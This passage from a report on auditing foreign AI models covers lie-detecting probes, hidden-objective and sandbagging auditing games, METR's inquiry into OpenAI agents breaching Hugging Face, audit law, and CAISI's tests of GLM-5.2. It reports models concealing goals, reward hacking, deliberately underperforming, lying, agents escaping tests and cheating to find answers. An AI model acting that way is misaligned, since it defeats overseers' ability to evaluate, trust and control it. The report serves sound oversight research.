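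More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The small effect of access is unsurprising because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs. The bank's auditor mostly needs more cases. Testing 50 random applicants from each group would typically give an error of about 0.10, which is larger than the gap itself. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 4,800 applicants from each group.

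The second task was to catch a cheating developer, and access mattered most for this task. The auditor asks about one input, but the developer secretly returns the model's response to a similar one, chosen to reverse the decision while keeping the model's confidence about the same. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

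If a foreign vendor hosts a credit model and returns only "approve" or "decline", an auditor could send it thousands of queries without noticing that the vendor had substituted a different model, unless the auditor had a genuine copy for comparison. A bank that runs the weights itself avoids this problem because it queries the model directly.

The third task used four real language models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In some conversations the models had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe had to identify which replies were lies, with no access to the instructions. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and 100 example conversations, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 conversations and no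 hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98.

The same probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models chose a different answer under pressure from the one they gave under neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. The score on that test was highest when the probe was given only the text and word probabilities, and it dropped somewhat as hidden layers were added. Training on more examples of the original kinds of lie also made performance on new kinds slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had overfitted to the lies in the training data, perhaps by picking up traces of the instruction to deceive.

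This last result raises a concern about using a lie detector to certify a foreign model. The auditor has to train the detector on lies they can produce, but it needs to catch lies the developer may have built into the model.

The three tasks support Casper and colleagues' argument about manipulation but weaken the general claim that more access makes a better audit. They leave much of the original argument untested, because the probes only read activations. They didn't use gradients to search for attacks, fine-tune the target or examine training data and documents. Two of the tasks also used tiny classifiers, and the paper's trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data, which inflates the results. Goyal and colleagues point out that a different method might do better with the same access.

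### Searches for hidden objectives

An auditing game comes closer to a real audit because people have to find something without knowing what it is. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training in ways the designers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access did not.

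The game is weaker evidence for white-box access when the auditor is examining a foreign open-weight model, though people often cite it as proof that auditors need such access. The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe had the training data as well as the weights, and a bank would lack that data. Comparing that team with the API team therefore can't show how useful the weights alone would have been. With one model and four teams, luck and skill could also explain some of the difference.

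Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead, and replaces the single model with 56, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. This rule is generous, because a regulator would get little help from an auditor who reported ten suspicions if nine were false.

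The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. White-box tools helped on the easier models but did slightly worse than chat alone on those with the strongest training against confession. One white-box tool, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

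API access may not be enough to run the best black-box tools. These tools don't look inside the model, but they still needed control over the raw text, or the ability to write the first words of the model's answer, and a hosted service may allow neither. A bank with the weights on its own server can always do both. Some of the practical value of open weights may therefore come from avoiding the host's restrictions, apart from what the activations reveal.

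*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of UK AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied the harder problem of detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two using the models' outputs and activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. After 80 more hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

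Fine-tuning was nonetheless the most useful method. Training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of the models made to underperform. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This may not matter much to a hospital that only wants to know how capable a model is, but it would matter a lot to a regulator who wanted to accuse the developer of deceit. Taylor and colleagues note that their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and that they tested too few models to estimate how often the methods would work.

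Later work gives some grounds for optimism about fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a restricted form of fine-tuning worked on all seven *AuditBench* models tested. The researchers had first screened 13 models and kept only the seven that clearly showed their supposed behaviour. This made the experiment cleaner, but an auditor of an unknown model can't remove the difficult cases in advance.

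All these models also got their hidden behaviours from narrow, deliberate training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with the training method and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. A foreign government that tampered with a model would also be training it deliberately, so these models may be closer to that threat than to accidental faults, but auditors still can't quote a success rate from them.

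### The investigation after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate. Their investigation is a rare public example of the access an auditor gets when a developer cooperates but sets the terms.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned and cooperated. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider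 pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound.

Within those limits, the investigators had extensive access. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' work, including their private reasoning, and the investigators spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't query the main model, which Redwood Research says accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't rerun it under different conditions to see what would have stopped it.

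The first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. To check it for gaps, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use this check whenever a developer supplies two kinds of record that ought to match. The investigation was originally planned for two days, and METR says the later visits led to significant revisions to the report.

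The investigators had to trust OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They caught these agents making mistakes and couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

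OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a high-level account of its scope and terms. METR states that, except where the report notes it, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it worried a harsh process might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. METR says this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. An auditor of a Chinese developer would probably feel the same pressure and have less chance of being invited back.

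### Ways to protect trade secrets during an audit

Developers and auditors can reduce their conflict over secrets by controlling where the audit happens and what information leaves the site. The main options are secure rooms, remote execution and encrypted evaluation.

In a secure room, the auditor works at the developer's premises on machines that don't allow copying. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or letting an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share at all. METR's trouble with its own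 AI analysts is a reason to be careful with such summaries.

A secure room protects the weights well, but nobody outside can repeat the tests. The auditor can't assume that the model in the room is the one customers use. Recording a hash of the model's files would help if the service could later prove that it runs the same files. If the developer is foreign, the room is probably in the developer's country and subject to that country's law, which may limit what the auditor can take out of the country.

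With remote execution, the auditor sends a test to the developer's servers and receives only the result. In one version, the auditor develops the test on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real ones. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access when it is flexible enough for the auditor to run any white-box method without being able to copy the weights. Building such a system is still an open research problem. Some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes over particular requests.

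The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the test as written, on the right model, and returned the true result. The second task in Goyal and colleagues' study simulates one breach of that trust, in which the developer returns genuine activations from the wrong input. Their probe detected the mismatch using the hidden layers, but plausible invented activations would be harder for the auditor to detect, though also harder for the developer to produce.

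Encrypted evaluation aims to keep both the developer's weights and the auditor's test questions secret. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. Special methods then compute a score from the encrypted data without revealing either, but they are far too slow for routine tests of large language models. A more practical version uses the protected processors described earlier, which run the model on the questions inside a sealed area and release only the score. A proof of the kind used in *zkLLM* could also show that a score came from weights the developer had committed to in advance.

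A valid proof of this sort establishes which calculation took place. It can't show that the auditor chose good questions, and an auditor who sees only a score can't follow up a strange answer. The proof covers the training data and the developer's records only if the developer includes them in the calculation, and someone must still verify that the records are genuine.

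## Who can inspect a foreign developer, and under what law

OpenAI voluntarily gave outside investigators access after the Hugging Face breach. If a developer in another country refuses to give a regulator similar access, the regulator has few ways to compel it.

### Why a regulator's power usually stops at the border

A state can write rules for foreign companies, but it can't enforce them in another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A German regulator could therefore order Alibaba to hand over its training records, but it couldn't send officials to Hangzhou to collect them. Chinese law might also stop Alibaba from complying, because the Data Security Law of 2021 requires a company to get the Chinese government's approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law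 enforcement agency.

A regulator can use control over access to its own market to gain inspection rights abroad, as the United States did in accounting. For more than a decade, Beijing kept out the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. The two governments signed an agreement in August 2022. That autumn the board's staff inspected two audit firms' work in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.

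The threat worked because the listed companies had a lot to lose. A developer that releases its weights for free earns little from foreign users, so it has less reason to give in. Moonshot's talks about a share of American hosting revenue suggest this may be changing.

Regulators can also put duties on the domestic user. The two House committees did this with Airbnb and the other American companies, but users can only hand over what they have. A large bank can make the right to audit a condition of its contract, but a small hospital seldom has the bargaining power to do so. Anyone who downloads open weights typically gets a licence in which the developer promises nothing. Finally, the law can require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative, so that the regulator has someone it can question.

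### The European Union's powers over model providers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

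A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

The Commission can start by requesting documents under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

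These powers are weakest for the open-weight models that a European bank or hospital could inspect most freely. Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative or the full documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of active weights and the number of word fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, that gives

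$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

or about a third of the threshold. Larger models exceed it, and the Commission can designate smaller ones on other grounds. The exemption also requires a genuinely free licence, so developers whose newer licences make large commercial users negotiate separately may lose it. All of them still owe a copyright policy and a training summary, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

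So far the Commission has publicly used only the first of its powers. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, though the Commission has not named them. The answers to the second set could give an auditor of a Chinese open-weight model some of the missing information about its training.

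Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects foreign providers to have appointed a representative. His firm acts as a representative, so the requests are good for its business, but the Act does impose this duty.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents their agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases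 from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. If a developer made no record of what its agents did, a legal power to demand records would not help much.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents were in tests when they escaped. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore think the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that it does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, Europe's inspectors have little authority while a developer trains and tests a model,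 which is when someone could most easily build in concealed behaviour.

Enforcement would be even harder against a company with no European office or assets. The Commission could bar a hosted service from the market, but it couldn't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that Europeans had already downloaded.

### Chinese approval and American proposals

China checks services before the public can use them. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

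A Chinese company that builds a public service on someone else's model must choose one already on file with the authorities, who can also have non-compliant foreign services blocked. This gives China much firmer control over foreign models than the EU has. But the tests mostly check for unlawful and politically unwelcome content, so passing them is little evidence that a model can do a bank's work competently. The rules also don't cover tools that a company uses only internally.

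The United States has no comparable federal law. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so the wording includes foreign developers. Covered developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework.

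A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose any material limits on that access. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

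The bill would do much less for an auditor of a typical Chinese model. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing power that the bill's definition requires. A foreign company above the thresholds would have to file a statement naming its owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a private company, which could reveal stakes held by state investment funds. It would also have to name three contacts, but none would have to be in the United States. The penalty for not filing would be only $10,000 a day.

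The audits also cover only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. They would probably never address a model that left allergies out of patient summaries.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. An earlier House bill would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). All four are based in the United States or belong to an American company, so American proposals concentrate inspection on developers that American courts can already reach.

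### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia had fewer powers than the EU has when it dealt with OpenAI, an American developer. In December 2025, the Australian government decided to rely on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act. In 2026, it questioned OpenAI over access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Goyal and colleagues list a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents among the incidents that led to calls for better oversight.

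Australia's Privacy Act covers overseas businesses that operate in the country, and the privacy commissioner can demand documents from them, but only about the handling of personal information. Australian criminal law on unauthorised computer access can cover acts abroad that affect Australian systems. However, a prosecutor must prove that someone knew the access was unauthorised, and would struggle to do so if an AI agent had broken in without instructions. Neither law gives officials a general right to inspect the model or rerun the test.

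OpenAI still had good reasons to answer, since it does business in Australia and the United States is a close ally of Australia. If an Australian hospital had downloaded a Chinese developer's model weights, that developer might have neither reason to answer.

American law also has gaps in incident reporting. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because that law defines reportable incidents narrowly. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours when a developer loses control of a frontier model.

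### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain's inspection of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, is the best-documented attempt to make a foreign supplier's technology safe in this way. Huawei had sold equipment to British networks since the mid-2000s. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, the government created an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators.

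The board's annual reports describe several protections for the centre's independence. The centre's staff held Developed Vetting, the clearance for people with regular access to top-secret material. GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), led the appointment of senior staff. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and found no major problem.

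The inspectors could read the source code that Huawei's programmers had written for products used in Britain. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that network equipment runs. If the inspectors compiled the source code themselves and got the same binary as the one in the network, they would know that the equipment was running the code they had reviewed.

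Inspectors of Huawei's software generally couldn't confirm that the source code they reviewed matched the deployed product, because Huawei's build process was too disorganised to repeat reliably. The UK oversight board's 2019 report describes poor control over component versions, outdated tools and some compilers that gave different results from the same code. The inspectors could find flaws in the source code, but they couldn't confirm that the deployed product had the same flaws, or only those flaws.

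The code was also poor. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and some of those versions were old. When someone finds a security flaw in the library, engineers have to fix every copy.

From 2015 to 2017 the board concluded that Britain was managing the risks sufficiently. It could give only "limited assurance" in 2018 and again in 2019, when it also reported no material progress on the problems it had raised. The centre had found bad engineering, which an attacker from any country could exploit. The NCSC did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference, but the centre had no way to determine whether Huawei might one day act on Beijing's orders.

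In January 2020, after years of these findings, the British government restricted Huawei rather than removing it, keeping it out of the most sensitive parts of the network and capping its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC judged that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and was no longer confident that the risk could be managed. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The American government and many Conservative MPs had also been pressing for removal, so the technical reason was probably not the only one.

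### Kaspersky and TikTok

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offered inspection after the US government ordered its products off federal systems in 2017. It opened a transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and others later. Visitors could read the source code and rebuild the software to compare it with the released version, a check the inspectors in Banbury had been unable to complete. The US Commerce Department still banned its sales in 2024. The department was concerned that the Russian government could compel the company to misuse its software's deep access to customers' machines through an update, and inspecting earlier code does not protect against that.

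TikTok, then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, arranged for the American company Oracle to host its US data, review its source code and build the app from the reviewed code. The Justice Department told a court in 2024 that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. TikTok would have changed much of the code by then. Congress had already passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it banned in the US, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

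### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee open their report on Chinese AI models with the example of Huawei. A House committee warned about the company in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that the problem will be worse with AI, because tracing a model that companies have adapted and renamed is far harder than finding a radio on a tower.

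An open-weight model is harder to trace than a base station but easier to manage in other ways. A bank can compare hashes to confirm within seconds that it is running the model it tested, which the inspectors in Banbury couldn't do for Huawei's equipment in years. The developer also can't change the model overnight, as Kaspersky could change its software, unless the bank installs a new version. Neither advantage applies when the model runs on the developer's own servers, a situation much like Kaspersky's.

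The comparison overstates what an inspector can learn from the file, because nobody can read weights the way the inspectors in Banbury read source code. To do the equivalent of rebuilding Huawei's software, an auditor would have to repeat the training from the developer's data and code, then check that it produced the same weights. That would cost about as much as the original training and, as with fine-tuning, the result would rarely match exactly. So an auditor can confirm which weights a bank is running, but not that they came from the training the developer describes.

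The British case also shows that an inspection can fail for external reasons. The centre relied on Huawei for access, and its confidence depended on a supply chain that the US government could disrupt. A European hospital that relies on a hosted American model is exposed to US government action in much the same way.

### Public, private and embedded auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing audit systems, most of them American, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, checks were expensive, the risks were poorly understood and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the supervision of public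 bodies.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests, while private firms could do most black-box tests and audits of management and security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. They did not measure which systems worked best, and they assumed that the developer and the auditor are in the same jurisdiction. A foreign developer may be least willing to admit the public body best suited to run sensitive tests.

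Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, argues for a competitive private market because testing methods change faster than law. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved poor, and would bar verifiers that have not shown they are independent of the AI industry. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and verifiers competing for a few very large customers would have a reason to be lenient.

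Evidence from pollution audits suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

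Huawei funded the centre in Banbury, but the centre still produced damaging findings, perhaps because the government had much influence over senior appointments and published the results. An AI law could similarly let developers pay into a fund while a regulator assigns the auditors.

Embedded evaluators work inside a laboratory for long periods, with access to staff and unreleased models. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of them and a larger body of outside auditors with less access but more independence. Embedded evaluators could watch training as it happens and question the people doing it, which no later test can replace. But they also come to depend on the laboratory for continued access, a pressure METR's investigators felt to some degree after only six days at OpenAI.

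Placing evaluators inside a developer in a hostile country looks unrealistic for now. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, and that year police in Beijing detained five employees of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm. An American evaluator at DeepSeek would have to take the risk of detention seriously. The US government also seems unlikely to accept a Chinese evaluator at OpenAI. Both governments might accept an evaluator from a third country such as Singapore, but neither has agreed to this.

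Mutual recognition would let one country accept another's audit instead of repeating it. About 30 countries already do this for security certificates on IT products, under an arrangement called Common Criteria. Neither China nor Russia is a member, and in 2014 the members limited automatic recognition mostly to less demanding evaluations. AI audits would probably follow the same pattern, with allies sharing basic tests and repeating the sensitive ones. A Dutch hospital could reasonably reuse a British test of whether a model resists jailbreaks, provided the hospital runs the same version with the same safeguards. It would still need its own test on Dutch patient records.

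### Secrecy and the auditor's own national interest

Security clearance lets an auditor use intelligence about a developer and handle dangerous test results. But requiring it excludes most foreign experts and makes the findings hard to check. For example, the House committees' report has a classified annex, so a bank deciding whether to drop Qwen can't assess any evidence in it. A government that wants banks to act on secret evidence could at least publish its conclusion, how confident it is, and which model versions are concerned.

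Government auditors also have their own interests. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its current name in 2025, it told the body both to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A Brazilian or Indonesian bank therefore has reason to check CAISI's results on Chinese models, though the second job doesn't make those results wrong. Intelligence agencies have a further conflict, because they could exploit a flaw in a popular foreign model if they kept it secret. The NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, which both defends British networks and spies on foreign ones.

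With an open-weight model, outsiders can check for this kind of bias if the auditor publishes the prompts, settings, raw answers and file hashes. A bank in Jakarta could then rerun an American test of Qwen on its own copy and compare the results. With a hosted model, the developer could refuse the bank access or change the model before the second test. The bank would therefore do better to commission auditors from two countries with different interests to test the same dated version in the same week.

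## Testing capability, safeguards and resistance to attack

A government that can't inspect a foreign developer can still test how the developer's model behaves. Testers give the model tasks or attack it, then score what it does. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, have published several such tests of Chinese models, covering capability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions. Capability is how well a model performs difficult tasks. Safeguards, mostly trained refusals, should stop it from helping a user do harm.

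A bank should be very concerned if a customer's email can make its complaints model send other customers' data to a stranger. Whether the model would help a criminal write malware may not matter much to the bank, because its staff are unlikely to ask for that help.

### Setting up a test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its testing procedure in unusual detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service or any other host, so Z.ai could not see the questions or give the testers special treatment.

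CAISI chose to test the FP8 version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own customers. This makes the results more realistic, but a bank that compresses the model further, to 4 bits, would be running a version CAISI didn't test.

Next, CAISI applied Z.ai's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce the company's published scores on two public tests, one in graduate-level science and one in mathematics. If a tester's copy scores far below the developer's figure, the tester may have set it up incorrectly, which could lower every later result too. On the mathematics tests, CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower, a bigger difference than any between the models CAISI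 compared on those tests.

CAISI had to access the closed American models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions without system-level safeguards (filters that work outside the model) so that blocked answers wouldn't lower the scores. The public can't use those versions.

### Scores and contamination

The table gives CAISI's main capability scores in per cent, with their standard errors.

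| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
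| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | Yes | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. For GLM-5.2 on PortBench, that range is roughly 33 to 51%, so a buyer can't tell from its two-point deficit against DeepSeek V4 Pro which model is better. The mathematics scores are all so close to 100% that a buyer can hardly use them to compare the models.

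Public tests are also vulnerable to contamination. Their questions, and often the answers, circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them and reproduce a memorized solution instead of working one out. To avoid this, CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden checks then measure how much of the new version works.

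Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's abilities lay roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on the public bug-fixing test but by 36 on PortBench, where CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would PortBench being a harder test. The scores in CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published two months earlier, make the harder test a more plausible explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on the bug-fixing test and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as GLM-5.2. So the drop isn't peculiar to Chinese models, and it doesn't show that Z.ai trained on the answers. Buyers have reason to distrust the public score under either explanation, because it was a poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar work.

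A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which tests to publish. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months before it, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. A government could pick tests selectively too, but CAISI says it committed to its set in advance and did not choose tests by their results. Even so, a tester who already knows where Chinese models tend to be weak could design a set that focuses on those areas.

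Keeping test questions private doesn't help if the model can look up the answers. While the American start-up Frontier was testing Kimi K3, the model got online through a misconfigured test environment and found the solution on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber capability tests. Testers therefore have to review what the model did as well as count its correct answers.

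### Putting many tests on one scale

A simple average of these percentages would treat a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The AI models are the students. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

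$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

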